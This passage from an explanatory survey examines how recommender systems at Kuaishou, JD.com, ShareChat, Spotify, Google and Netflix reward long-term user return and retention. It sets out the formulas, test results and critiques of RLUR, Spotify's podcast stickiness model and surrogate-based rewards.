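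Two deep Q-learning systems then put return into the reward itself. Zheng's 2018 news recommender supplemented clicks with how often readers came back, according to *Deep reinforcement learning for search, recommendation, and online advertising* (2018). FeedRec, which Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, developed with the Chinese online retailer JD.com, used the reward

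clicks + 0.005 × items viewed + 0.005 × β/v

where v is the number of days between visits and β is a constant. Dividing by v makes quick returns worth far more than slow ones. Shortening a gap from two days to one adds β/2 to the last measure, while shortening it from ten days to nine adds only β/90. The policy therefore has most to gain from people who already visit nearly every day.

Ordinary deep Q-learning was unstable on JD.com's logs. Its performance peaked after about 40 rounds of training and then fell quickly. FeedRec therefore trains a user simulator alongside the policy, which predicts the user's response, the time spent, whether the user leaves and how long they stay away. Zou and colleagues estimated the results from logs:

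| FeedRec trained on | Clicks per session | Items viewed per session | Days between visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks | 2.62 | 18.1 | 6.96 |
| Items viewed | 2.82 | 21.8 | 4.88 |
| Return time | 3.72 | 23.5 | 3.93 |
| All three | 4.03 | 25.6 | 3.90 |

The estimates are probably too unreliable to make a strong case for longer horizons, although they show the policy trained only on return time getting more clicks than the one trained on clicks. The same procedure estimated an average gap between visits of 16.5 days for a standard supervised model, while the average in the logs was 5.2 days and the longest gap was 17. An ordinary recommender is very unlikely to keep the average customer away for that long. The test logs also cover only two days, which is shorter than the gaps in the table.

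### Why return is a difficult reward

Like other long-term signals, a user's return comes late and can't be credited to any one video. People also come back, or stay away, because of events unrelated to the app. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, 2023) add that retention differs between weekdays and weekends and depends heavily on how active a person already is. For example, someone who opens an app ten times a day has short gaps between visits whatever it shows them.

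Xue, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *AURO*, measured how much return behavior drifts on a short-video platform. They looked only at the start of each session, to limit the influence of different recommendations. The average probability of returning the next day was about 70 percent in one week and about 81 percent in another. Kuaishou's gain in next-day retention was 0.053 percent after more than 100 days of live training. An A/B test can separate this gain from the drift because both groups are measured over the same weeks, but a policy that learns from raw return times has to detect an effect that is tiny compared with the drift.

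### How RLUR works

Kuaishou's method is called Reinforcement Learning for User Retention (RLUR). A session begins when someone opens the app and ends when they leave. During a session, the app makes a series of requests, each returning six videos. The state includes the user's age, gender and location, statistics on their past behavior, the videos from the last three requests and the user's responses to them, and features of the candidate videos.

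The policy doesn't choose videos directly. Eight models already predict how the user will respond to each candidate: watch time, a short view, a long view, a like, a follow, a forward, a comment and a visit to the creator's page. The action is a list of eight weights, each between 0 and 4, and the score of video j is

a₁x_{j1} + a₂x_{j2} + … + a₈x_{j8}

where x_{jk} is the prediction of model k. The six videos with the highest scores make up the slate. Suppose that one video has a long-view score of 0.8 and a follow score of 0.1, and another has 0.5 and 0.3. With equal weights the first one wins, 0.9 to 0.8. If the policy doubles the weight on follows, the second one wins, 1.1 to 1.0.

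This turns a choice among a huge number of videos into a choice of eight numbers. But because no weight is negative, a video that scores lower than another on all eight predictions can never outrank it. If something brings people back but isn't reflected in these predictions, RLUR cannot favor it.

#### Counting time in sessions

The return-time reward is zero at every request except the last one in a session, where it is the time T until the user comes back. The aim is to make the discounted sum small:

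T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

Here T₁ is the gap after the current session, T₂ the gap after the next one, and so on. The critic that estimates this sum uses a discount factor of 1 between requests in the same session and 0.95 from one session to the next. If the factor were 0.95 at every request, the gap after a session of 20 requests would have 38 percent of its full weight at the first request, and the gap after a second session of the same length would have 14 percent. In RLUR, these weights are 100 and 95 percent.

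By the usual rule of thumb, a discount factor of 0.95 gives RLUR a horizon of about 20 sessions. On the short-video platform used in experiments for ResAct, a related project, the middle half of users had average gaps of 4.3 to 11.3 hours between sessions. Twenty such gaps add up to roughly four to nine days, so RLUR's horizon for a typical user is probably closer to a week than a month.

#### Making return times comparable

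To reduce noise, RLUR divides each gap by a prediction of it. Cai and colleagues took a cutoff T_β that 60 percent of gaps fall below and trained a classifier to estimate the probability p that a given gap will be shorter than this. Markov's inequality then gives a lower bound on the expected gap:

E[T] ≥ P(T ≥ T_β) × T_β ≈ (1 − p) T_β

The bound serves as the predicted return time, and the normalized reward is T / [(1 − p) T_β], capped at 3. The policy is trained to keep this number low. If the cutoff T_β is 20 hours, the prediction for a frequent user with p = 0.9 is 2 hours, so a 4-hour gap scores 2. For an occasional user with p = 0.2, the prediction is 16 hours, and the same gap scores 0.25.

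The prediction cannot exceed the cutoff, however rarely someone visits, so every gap of more than three cutoffs, or 60 hours in this example, gets the maximum score of 3. A user who comes back after three days gets the same score as one who comes back after a month, although the second is much closer to leaving for good.

Frequent and occasional users have different habits, and normalization doesn't remove all the differences between them. RLUR therefore trains one policy for highly active users and another for less active ones. With a single policy, the highly active users would dominate the training.

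#### Immediate feedback and novelty

A reward that arrives once per session gives the policy little to learn from. Cai and colleagues observed that people who respond more to videos also tend to return sooner, so they added a second critic for immediate feedback. Its reward for each request is the watch time in seconds plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares. Keeping the critics separate prevents this frequent signal from interfering with the estimate of return time.

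The second critic also receives a novelty bonus, computed by random network distillation. This technique uses two neural networks with the same design and random initial weights. One stays fixed, and the other learns to reproduce its output for the user histories in the data. The error is larger for unusual histories, so adding it to the reward encourages the policy to explore situations that are rare in the data.

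Each policy then minimizes

λ_T Q_T − λ_I Q_I

where Q_T is the estimated cumulative return time, Q_I is the estimated cumulative immediate reward, and both weights are 1. RLUR therefore maximizes watch time and interactions as well as shortening the time until the next visit. (Another Kuaishou method from 2023, a constrained actor-critic, handles several goals by treating some of them as constraints.) The balance may even favor watch time. Taken literally, one extra second of watching offsets a full unit of normalized return time, the difference between coming back when predicted and staying away twice as long. Cai and colleagues mention no rescaling that would change this.

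#### Keeping training stable

By the time a return arrives, hours or days later, the policy has changed, so it always learns from data that an older version produced. A common remedy adds a penalty for departing from the logged actions, but in Kuaishou's tests this either failed to stabilize training or slowed learning too much. RLUR instead multiplies the policy's loss for each example by a factor that depends on how much more probable the logged action has become under the new policy. Cai and colleagues explain that examples with a larger shift should count for less. The formula they print is

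exp(max{λ [log p(a | s) − log p_b(a | s)], 0})

where p is the new policy's probability density and p_b the logging policy's. As printed, this can never be less than 1, so it can't reduce any weight. It would fit the explanation with a minus sign before the maximum. With their setting of λ = 1.5, an action that had become twice as probable would then count about a third as much.

### RLUR's results

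The offline test used a simulator built from KuaiRand:

| Method | Average return time (days) | Returned the next day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy method | 2.036 | 58.7% |
| TD3 | 2.009 | 59.2% |
| RLUR, return critic only, γ = 0 | 2.001 | 59.6% |
| RLUR, return critic only, γ = 0.9 | 1.961 | 60.1% |
| Full RLUR | 1.892 | 61.8% |

The cross-entropy method tries many random settings of the weights, keeps the best and samples again near them. RLUR brought users back 0.144 days, or about three and a half hours, sooner than this method did. Looking beyond the next return accounts for 0.040 days of the gain, based on the difference between the two simplified versions. The added techniques, including the immediate critic, account for 0.069 days. If this simulator, like KuaiSim, makes users return sooner after a high immediate reward, its design favors a policy that also trains on immediate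 reward.

The live test compared RLUR with the cross-entropy method on randomly chosen Kuaishou users for more than 100 days. The gap between the groups widened slowly until day 80, rose sharply until day 100 and then leveled off for app opens:

| Measure | RLUR compared with the cross-entropy method |
| --- | --- |
| App opens | +0.450% |
| Daily active users | +0.2% |
| Next-day retention | +0.053% |
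| Seventh-day retention | +0.063% |

Cai and colleagues consider a change of 0.01 percent in retention or 0.1 percent in daily users statistically significant on platforms of this size. On an app with 400 million daily users, Kuaishou's approximate size in 2026, 0.2 percent is 800,000 people. App opens rose more than daily users did, so each daily user opened the app about 0.25 percent more often. Slightly more than half of the additional opens came from people opening the app more often on days when they used it anyway.

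The test is good evidence that the complete system increased visits, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding return. RLUR adapts its weights to each user and request, while the cross-entropy method searches for fixed weights, so some of the gain could have come from personalization alone. Some could also have come from the immediate critic. Comparing RLUR with the same policy trained without the return critic would have separated these effects. Cai and colleagues also treat retention as a sign of satisfaction, which the test can't establish.

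### Later work on return time

*ResAct* (Xue, Cai and colleagues, 2022) keeps the new policy close to the logging policy. Each action is a list of numbers that the system matches with videos, much like Kuaishou's hyper-action. A variational autoencoder learns to imitate the logging policy and proposes 20 actions that policy might have taken. A second network adds a small correction to each proposal, and a critic selects the corrected action with the highest Q-value. This avoids the extrapolation error of a policy that searches freely, because every option lies near actions in the log.

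ResAct also measures return time relative to each person's habits. The reward is

the smaller of the user's average gap and 11.3 hours, divided by the actual gap

rounded down to a whole number, with a maximum of 5. Someone who usually comes back after 10 hours earns 2 for returning after 4 hours and nothing for returning after 12. The stated purpose is to prevent highly active users from dominating, yet the limit of 11.3 hours works against this. Someone who normally stays away for two days earns nothing for returning after one, although that would double how often they visit.

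On logs from nearly 100,000 users, ResAct had an estimated average reward of 0.798 for return time, compared with 0.684 for the best alternative and about 0.64 for simply imitating the old policy. When the researchers added 20 random actions to the proposals, the estimate fell to 0.550, which supports their decision to keep proposals close to the logged actions. They ran no live test. In an ethics statement, they write that the method "will inevitably cause addiction issues", and they suggest limiting personalization for some users, for example by age.

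AURO handles the drift in return behavior by adding a network that gives similar summaries to states with similar estimated values. When user behavior changes, the values and summaries change too, which signals the policy to adapt. Adapting requires exploration, so the system generates several experimental actions and discards those with poor estimated Q-values. This protects users only as far as the Q-value estimates are accurate, which is least certain just after behavior has changed. *AURO* reports that the method outperformed competing methods in a simulator and on a live short-video platform.

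*Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024) assigns the retention reward to a whole list of items, which the policy builds step by step. A generative flow network learns to produce lists with a probability proportional to their reward, so it produces a variety of good lists instead of just one. *PrefRec* replaces the handwritten reward with a learned one.

Kuaishou's search team also used a learned reward, described by Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *SaFRO*. Search provides even less data than the video feed, with about a tenth as many positive interactions for the same amount of use. Return time is also ambiguous, because someone may search again quickly when the first results were useless. Zhou and colleagues therefore set the reward to zero if the user follows up with a related query. Otherwise it is

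½ exp(−g/T) + ½ R

where g is the time until the next query divided by a typical gap for that user, T is a constant, and R is 1 if the user searches again the next day and 0 if not. A model learns to predict this reward from the query and the list of results.

The policy again chooses ranking weights. For each query it samples up to 32 sets of weights and, like ByteDance's slate policy, learns from the reward model's scores for the resulting lists. The full reward also includes clicks and long views. The method doesn't sum discounted rewards over later searches, so it treats each query as a single decision and accounts for the future only through the user's predicted return.

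In simulation, SaFRO had an estimated next-day retention of 81.7 percent, compared with 80.3 percent for AURO and 80.1 percent for RLUR. In a two-month live test on 10 percent of search traffic, it increased watch time by 0.611 percent compared with a policy trained for engagement, reduced repeat queries on the same subject by 0.319 percent, and significantly increased search retention. SaFRO thus improved retention despite its simpler treatment of time, although no live test compared it with RLUR.

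### ShareChat's one-step alternative

Two years earlier, the social media company ShareChat had left out planning altogether. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues, 2024) also treats ranking weights as the action, here for predictions of nine kinds of behavior. It looks for the one setting that works best for everyone, or for everyone using a particular feed. Because each setting stays in place for many visits, the researchers can compare users' overall behavior under different settings without having to attribute it to particular recommendations. However, they can't adjust the weights as a session develops.

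To collect data, they assigned randomized weights to 4.5 million users and recorded their behavior for three weeks. They advise against drawing the weights uniformly from a range around the current values. With eight weights, the chance that all fall in the middle 80 percent of their ranges is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, so most users would get at least one extreme setting. Drawing from a bell curve keeps more users close to the current values.

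The value of a new setting is then an average of the observed rewards, with more influence for users whose weights were close to it:

V̂ = Σ wᵢrᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where rᵢ is the reward from user i and wᵢ is the importance weight. The setting with the highest V̂ may just have been lucky with a few users. Jeunen and colleagues therefore maximize a pessimistic lower bound, roughly V̂ minus 1.96 standard errors. Given an estimated gain of 3 percent with a margin of 4 and another of 1 percent with a margin of 0.5, this rule picks the second, because its lower bound is 0.5 percent instead of −1.

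The usual standard error is too small when a few users supply most of the information. The researchers correct for this by replacing the sample size N in its formula with

Ñ = 1 + N(ESS − 1) / ESS

where ESS, the effective sample size, estimates how many equally informative users the data are worth. In their most cautious version, it is 1 divided by the largest share of the total weighted reward that comes from any one user. If one user among 10,000 accounts for half of the total, ESS is 2, Ñ is 5,001, and the margin of error roughly doubles. In simulations, this version needed up to 60 times fewer data points before its 95 percent intervals were as reliable as they should be.

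Even with millions of users, retention was too noisy to serve as the reward. The intervals for one learned policy allowed for an increase of 300 percent, which no change to a recommender could achieve. Jeunen and colleagues instead trained on a combination of metrics chosen because it had reliably detected changes in the company's long-term goal in past A/B tests. They then tested the learned weights on two short-video platforms for two weeks each. The table gives 95 percent intervals for the change from the existing weights:

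| Measure | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next-day retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |
| Learned reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |

The learned reward rose on both platforms, but retention rose significantly only on platform B, where each feed had its own weights. The existing weights were a strong baseline because ShareChat had already chosen them for their correlation with retention and tuned them in live tests. RLUR's gain of 0.053 percent falls inside the retention intervals for both platforms, so these tests can't show whether planning over many sessions does better or worse than choosing the weights once.

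## Optimizing over months: Spotify's podcast recommender

Kuaishou's RLUR had a horizon of roughly a week for a typical user, while Spotify trained part of its podcast recommender on what listeners did over 60 days. Maystre and colleagues presented the work at a workshop in 2022, and the method later went into production. The method predicts whether a listener will keep returning to the recommended show, rather than detecting how the recommendation changes everything they do in the app.

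### Measurement, attribution and coordination

Training on 60 days of listening raises three problems, which Maystre and colleagues call measurement, attribution and coordination. Measurement is hard because one recommendation has a tiny effect. Attribution is hard because later recommendations share the credit for a habit. Coordination is hard because separate teams control the recommendations.

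Even if Spotify picked some recommendations at random and compared people's total listening 60 days later, the ordinary variation between people would hide the effect of any one recommendation.

Coordination is still a problem at Spotify. The 2025 paper *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* describes a component, in use since March 2025, that decides how to mix content types such as music and podcasts in a list. The component is rewarded for short-term engagement, and the paper leaves long-term satisfaction to future work.

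Maystre and colleagues make these problems manageable by hypothesizing that recommendations create long-term value mostly by starting lasting habits with particular shows. This suits podcasts, because a show keeps releasing episodes with the same hosts and similar topics. Shows also differ a lot in how well they keep listeners, and a system trained on first listens doesn't account for that difference. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) took samples of newly released shows and counted the days on which people who had discovered a show listened to it over about two months. The average was 2.6 days for a show at the lower quartile, 3.4 at the median and 4.6 at the upper quartile.

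### Tracking a listener's history with one show

Spotify already represented each user's tastes as a list of numbers, u, and each show as another list. Multiplying the two lists, as in Kuaishou's hyper-action method, gives a score for how likely the user is to try the show. But u summarizes the user's overall tastes and hardly changes after a single listen, so it is a poor way to track what a recommendation has changed.

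Maystre and colleagues therefore added a content-relationship state, z, for each pair of user and show. It starts at zero and changes once a day:

z ← αz + (1 − α) × (1 if the user listened to the show that day, 0 if not)

The forgetting factor α, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old listening fades. The state contains several of these averages, each with a different α, which together distinguish a new listener from a lapsed one. With invented factors of 0.5 and 0.95, someone who first tried a show yesterday has the state (0.5, 0.05), while someone who listened every day for months and stopped a week ago has about (0.01, 0.70).

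A stickiness model then predicts on how many later days the user will listen to the show, given their tastes and their state. For a show the user has just discovered, the prediction is the product of u and a list of numbers θ for that show. Spotify finds θ by ordinary least squares, minimizing

Σ (θ·u − R)²

over people who discovered the show more than 60 days ago, where R is the number of the following 59 days on which they came back to it. Because u stays fixed, each show is a separate regression, which is much cheaper than retraining a large neural network. For shows with few listeners, the method pulls the estimate toward a typical value.

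These regressions use discoveries from anywhere in the app over a long period, so they have far more data than a model that used discoveries from only one banner. Pooling the data this way assumes that people who found a show by searching behave afterwards like people who found it through a banner.

The 60-day wait also means that the model has no information about a new release. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in a follow-up also called *Impatient Bandits*, explain that the model gives such shows a fixed default stickiness, whatever their content. To fix this, they have the model learn from the first days of listening.

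### Splitting the Q-value

In the formal model, each step is a day, and the reward is the number of shows the user listens to that day. The user sees many recommendations a day, but only one position, such as the banner, is being improved. The old policy, π₀, still fills the rest. Each day the user stays on the service with probability γ, regardless of what they have been shown. γ therefore acts as a discount factor, because a reward t days away counts only if the user is still there, which has probability γᵗ.

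The Q-value of recommending show a covers all later listening to all shows. Two assumptions reduce it to something that Spotify can estimate.

Maystre and colleagues assume, to begin with, that recommending a show affects listening to that show only. Listening to everything else is then the same whichever show fills the position, so

Q(s, a) = b(s) + E[listening to a if recommended] − E[listening to a if not]

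where b(s) is the listening expected without the recommendation. It is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the choice.

They also assume that the recommendation affects later listening only by changing the relationship state. Let p₁ be the chance that the user listens to the show today if the system recommends it, and p₀ the chance if it doesn't. Listening leads to state z⁺ and not listening to state z⁻. With V for the stickiness prediction, a user who listens with probability p is worth

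p [1 + γV(z⁺)] + (1 − p) γV(z⁻)

Subtracting this expression at p₀ from the same expression at p₁ leaves

Q(s, a) − b(s) = (p₁ − p₀) × [1 + γV(z⁺) − γV(z⁻)]

The first factor is how much the recommendation affects whether the user listens today. The second is how much listening today affects total listening by changing the user's relationship with the show. SlateQ also multiplies the chance of a response by a long-run value, but that value covers everything the user does afterwards.

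For shows the user has never tried, the formula becomes simpler still. With so many podcasts available, people rarely find a particular one on their own on a particular day, so p₀ and V(z⁻) are close to zero. Maystre and colleagues checked this with a group for whom the system chose shows but didn't display them. Those users were about a tenth as likely to discover the chosen show. The live system also replaces discounting with a plain 60-day count, which gives the score

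chance of a first listen × (1 + expected return days)

### An invented example

The table applies the full formula to four shows, with a 60-day count instead of discounting:

| Show | Chance of listening today: recommended / not | Later listening days: if they listen today / if not | Value of recommending it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New show A | 10% / 0% | 2 / 0 | 0.30 days |
| New show B | 7% / 0% | 4 / 0 | 0.35 days |
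| Current favorite | 60% / 55% | 30 / 29.5 | 0.08 days |
| Lapsed favorite | 12% / 2% | 8 / 3 | 0.60 days |

Show B is the better recommendation of the two new shows because it leads to more days of listening, even though more people will try show A. Per hundred users, A gets 10 first listens and 30 listening days, while B gets 7 first listens and 35 listening days.

The lapsed favorite has the highest value here, since a reminder might restart an old habit. The current favorite has the lowest because the user would probably have played it anyway, though a recommender that predicts listening would rank it first.

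The last two rows are also the least tested part of the method. Maystre and colleagues studied familiar shows only in old data, for three podcasts, and found that recommendations had the largest estimated effects on people who had not been listening much. But people who return to an old show unprompted may like it more than those who return because of a banner, so the formula could overstate the banner's effect. They did not test this part live and were unsure it was worth the engineering effort, since it would need states that update almost in real time.

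### What one step of improvement guarantees

The stickiness model learns from people who used Spotify under the old policy, π₀. Its predictions therefore include the effect of later reminders of a show on the home page and in playlists. Choosing the show with the highest Q-value under π₀ is one round of policy iteration, restricted to one position.

If the Q-values are exact, the new policy can't be worse than the old one. The difference in expected cumulative reward between the two policies equals the sum, over the days a user spends under the new policy, of

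Q(s, new choice) − Q(s, old choice)

No term in this sum is negative, because the new policy always picks the show with the highest Q-value. The method handles attribution by crediting each recommendation only for the difference it makes with everything else held fixed.

In practice, Q-values are estimates, which weakens the guarantee. Maystre and colleagues analyze a simplified system that sorts users into groups and knows the correct average Q-values for each group. If the system makes the new choice in a small share β of cases, the cumulative reward changes by β times the sum of the estimated gains, plus an error that shrinks with β². The error arises because a different policy leads users into different states. The theory doesn't rule out wrong estimates for a large change, so a live test is needed to check them.

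The guarantee also covers only one position at a time. If the banner team and the search team both switched to recommending the same show on the same day, each would count a gain that only one of them could deliver. Changing several positions together could in principle achieve more than improving them in turn. The method is practical in a large company because each team can keep its own short-term model and multiply its output by the stickiness predictions, which one central team maintains.

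### The banner test

The first A/B test used the banner on the home screen. In each of 12 markets, editors chose 3 to 74 shows exclusive to Spotify. For one week, each user received a recommendation for one show they had never played, and Maystre and colleagues followed their listening for 60 days. The control policy picked the show with the highest predicted chance of a first listen. The main treatment used the score above. Two variants used each show's average stickiness across all users, and one of these took its square root to reduce its influence.

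For 37 percent of users, all four policies chose the same show. Among the other 63 percent, the personalized long-term policy had these effects compared with the control:

| Measure, for the recommended show | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | +81% |
| Days with any listening over 60 days | +32% |
| First listens of at least 30 seconds | lower |

Median minutes also rose by more than 80 percent, so a few very heavy listeners can't explain the result. Spotify had trained its stickiness model on discoveries from all over the app, and the model's predictions closely matched what happened after banner recommendations.

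The 81 percent gain covers only 63 percent of users. If the other 37 percent listened about as much as those users did under the control, the gain across everyone in the test was about 51 percent. The policy was also trained on listening days, which rose much less than minutes. Minutes per listening day must have risen by about 37 percent, perhaps because the shows that kept people coming back had longer episodes. The figure also counts only minutes spent on the recommended show, and people might otherwise have spent some of those minutes on another podcast.

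### The nine-week test

The larger test addressed that last concern by measuring podcast listening across the whole app. It changed the order of shows in a row called "Shows you might like", which stayed near the top of the home screen for nine weeks. Users saw the row every time they opened the home screen, and tens of thousands of shows were eligible to appear in it. The control again ranked shows by the predicted chance of a first listen.

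| Measure, anywhere in the app | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Podcast minutes in week 8 | +1.7% |
| Minutes spent on podcasts discovered in the first six weeks | +6.2% |
| Users with at least one lasting discovery | +5.4% |

A lasting discovery was a new show that the user played on at least three days and for at least two hours in total during the first six weeks. The effect on total podcast minutes took many weeks to develop, so a two-week test would have underestimated it.

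A gain of 1.7 percent is much smaller than 81 percent, but it is better evidence of long-term value because it excludes listening that moved from one podcast to another. It is also a large effect for reordering a single row. Unlike the tests of RLUR, this one compared policies that shared the same short-term model, so the stickiness predictions account for the difference. However, the extra listening may have replaced some music, which podcast minutes don't include. Maystre and colleagues report no effect on the share of people who kept using Spotify.

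The new score could only reorder about a hundred candidates per user, so it could not promote a show outside that pool, even one the user would have kept listening to. Spotify has since also worked on the earlier stage, which selects the candidates. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) describes a 21-day test in which a generative model added candidates to those the existing ranker received. Streams of new shows outside users' habits rose by 14.3 percent, but the test did not measure whether people kept listening to those shows.

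### How much data the assumptions save

Maystre and colleagues used the banner test again to find out how much their assumptions had helped. They treated the control and the personalized policy as if they were two actions, and compared ways of estimating the value of each:

- total minutes of all podcasts over 60 days, which needs no assumptions about habits
- minutes of the recommended show over 60 days
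- the rate of first listens, multiplied by the average listening that followed 7,000 separate discoveries

Even with 2.56 million users, the estimate from total minutes was too noisy to distinguish the two policies. Its standard error was more than 350 times that of the last method. Since standard error falls only with the square root of the sample size, matching that precision would take more than 120,000 (350²) times as much data.

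This was an easy version of the problem because it had only two actions and didn't require estimating a value for each kind of user. Choosing among thousands of shows for particular users would be even harder.

The factor of 120,000 measures precision, though, not accuracy. The methods estimate the same difference only if a recommendation has no effect on other listening. If it does, the structured method's estimate is precise but omits this effect, and more data won't correct the omission. The nine-week test is reassuring because total podcast listening rose, but it checks the policy as a whole rather than the value of each recommendation.

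### What the model leaves out

In this model, the chance that a user leaves doesn't depend on what is recommended. Maystre and colleagues point out that a disappointed user could still be represented as someone who stays but listens to nothing. But they also assume that a recommendation affects only its own show, so this possibility doesn't affect the score. An irritating recommendation is therefore worth about zero, the same as one the user ignores. A system that has to avoid losing people would need to give irritating recommendations a negative value.

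The score also leaves out benefits to other shows. A first history podcast may lead someone to five others, but only the first counts. There is some evidence of such effects. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) analyzed a 2019 experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never played a podcast there. One group saw a row of shows personalized from their music listening, and the other saw a row of shows popular with people of their age, gender and country. Personalization raised podcast streams per user by 28.9 percent and seemed to change listening in parts of the app that the experiment did not alter. Among people who played any podcast, those with personalized rows spread their listening over fewer categories, with a diversity score 11.5 percent lower. These two sets of listeners may have differed to begin with, because personalization led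 more people to try a podcast.

That experiment's effects faded soon after it ended. This supports the idea that a first listen and a lasting habit need separate models, but it also suggests that some listening habits end when the recommendations stop.

Finally, the system still measures satisfaction by listening. Returning to a show on many days is probably a better sign of enjoyment than a click, but people can also return out of routine to a show they don't value much. Counting days also favors shows that publish often. Someone who plays every episode of a weekly show on its release day returns on about 8 days in the 60-day window, while an equally devoted listener to a daily show returns on nearly all of them. *Choice of Implicit Signal Matters* (2022), a paper on users' aspirations in podcast recommendation, notes that there has been little research on how the choice of engagement signal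 affects users and creators. The outcomes that Maystre and colleagues report are all counts of listening, so their tests can't show whether people were glad of the habits they formed.

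## Rewards from early signs of lasting use, 2022 to 2026

Spotify had to wait 60 days for each training label, which left its podcast model with no information about new shows. Other companies reward their models for user behavior that appears within hours or days and predicts lasting use. Statisticians call such an early sign a surrogate. The idea comes from medicine, where researchers may judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure because counting heart attacks would take years.

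### When an early sign can replace the outcome

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early signs into one prediction of a long-term outcome. Analysts first use old data to model the outcome (Y), such as whether someone is still active after six months, from early signs (S) and earlier facts about the user (X). In a new experiment, they wait only long enough to observe S, then predict Y for every user and compare the average predictions for the treatment and control groups.

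*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) gives the main condition for this to work. With W for the version of the recommender that a user gets, it is

W ⊥ Y | S, X

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Two users with the same background and the same early behavior must be equally likely to stay, whichever version they had. The recommender's whole effect on the outcome therefore has to pass through the early signs. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that this also rules out any unmeasured factor that influences both the early signs and the outcome. Finally, the link between S and Y must be the same in the new experiment as in the old data.

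An invented example shows how a good predictor can be a bad target. The early sign is opening at least ten items on the first day:

| Users | Number | Show the early sign | Return the next month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keen | 500 | 80% | 90% |
| Casual | 500 | 20% | 30% |

Suppose that within each group, people with and without the sign return equally often. Across all users, 78 percent of those with the sign come back, compared with 42 percent of those without it, so the sign predicts return well. A new recommender with more sensational thumbnails then raises the share of users who show the sign from 50 to 70 percent. The return rate stays at 60 percent because nobody has become keener, although the old pattern would imply a rise to about 67 percent. If the thumbnails also put off one in twenty of the people who would have returned, the rate falls to 57 percent even though more users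 show the sign. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox.

Knowing in advance which users are keen would correct the first error but not the second, because the annoyance affects whether people return without changing how many items they open.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions about surrogates from a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Most thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. The exceptions included changes to content quality, which recommenders make all the time. The experts expected surrogates learned from ordinary logs to be biased, because people with more free time are both more active now and likely to stay longer. They preferred surrogates learned from past experiments, but few platforms have run enough long experiments.

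These experts mainly wanted surrogates for judging A/B tests. Training on a surrogate is riskier because an A/B test applies it to a change engineers have already designed, while training searches for anything that raises it. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds a link between activity on day 7 and day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did in the old data.

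*Estimating the Longterm Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes another bias. If one treatment usually leads to more treatments later, a surrogate model also attributes the effects of those later treatments to the early sign. Someone who saves a recipe today may also get better recipe recommendations next week, so a model fitted to logs can overestimate the effect of the save itself.

### Google's search for surrogates

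Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, looked for early signs on a platform with billions of users. They followed 2 million people who rarely visited at first. Only 2.3 percent had become frequent visitors five months later. Wang and colleagues, all of them at Google, considered five kinds of behavior:

- **Diversity:** how widely a user's viewing spreads over topics.
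- **Repeated consumption:** the share of items the user had already consumed before.
- **High-quality consumption:** the share of items that the user mostly finished or spent a long time on.
- **Persistent topics:** the share of topics that the user came back to more than a set number of times.
- **Page revisits:** the time between visits to the homepage, the search page or an item's page, counting only visits with some high-quality consumption.

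They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict who would become a frequent visitor. Its inputs were each user's behavior in weeks 3 and 4 and how it had changed since weeks 1 and 2. Given one user who became frequent and one who didn't, the model ranked the first higher 69 percent of the time. Within groups of users who had consumed similar amounts at the start, this fell to between 57 and 63 percent, so some of the original accuracy probably came from how active users already were.

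The time between homepage visits was the most important input in all six groups. Topic diversity, or its recent change, was among the top five in each. Wang and colleagues chose these two as surrogates, arguing that a pattern that stays important across different samples of users is more likely to be a cause. Resampling guards against chance findings, but not against a hidden factor such as free time, which would appear in every sample.

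They measured diversity by entropy:

D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the last two weeks' items that belong to topic i. Two equally common topics give a D of 0.69, and five give 1.61. When a user consumes a recommended item, its reward is multiplied by

exp[5 × (D after the item − D before it)]

Suppose a user has watched five cooking videos and five football videos. The user's first astronomy video raises D from 0.69 to 0.93 and earns about 3.3 times its usual reward, while another cooking video earns 0.98 times its usual reward. An item that the user ignores earns no reward, even if its topic is new.

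The homepage surrogate multiplies an item's reward by 11 if the user returns to the homepage within a set time and finds something worth watching there. Both surrogates went into a REINFORCE recommender like the one at YouTube, and the control used the same algorithm without them.

The diversity reward significantly raised a measure of overall enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visiting. Both gains grew during the test, and users consumed more topics. The homepage reward increased the number of satisfying views and also increased visits, mostly among people who had visited rarely. The sizes of these gains appear only in charts. The diversity test is more informative because its reward didn't include visits. The homepage policy was trained to bring people back soon, so the increase in visits mostly shows that the training worked.

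### Netflix's reward design

In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain that Netflix treats recommendation as a contextual bandit and puts most of its effort into defining the reward. Retention is the company's main goal, but they consider it impractical to optimize retention alone, so the reward for a title combines the member's actions, such as playing it, finishing it and giving it a thumbs-up. Engineers form a hypothesis about which behavior reflects satisfaction, change the reward to match, train a new policy and run an A/B test.

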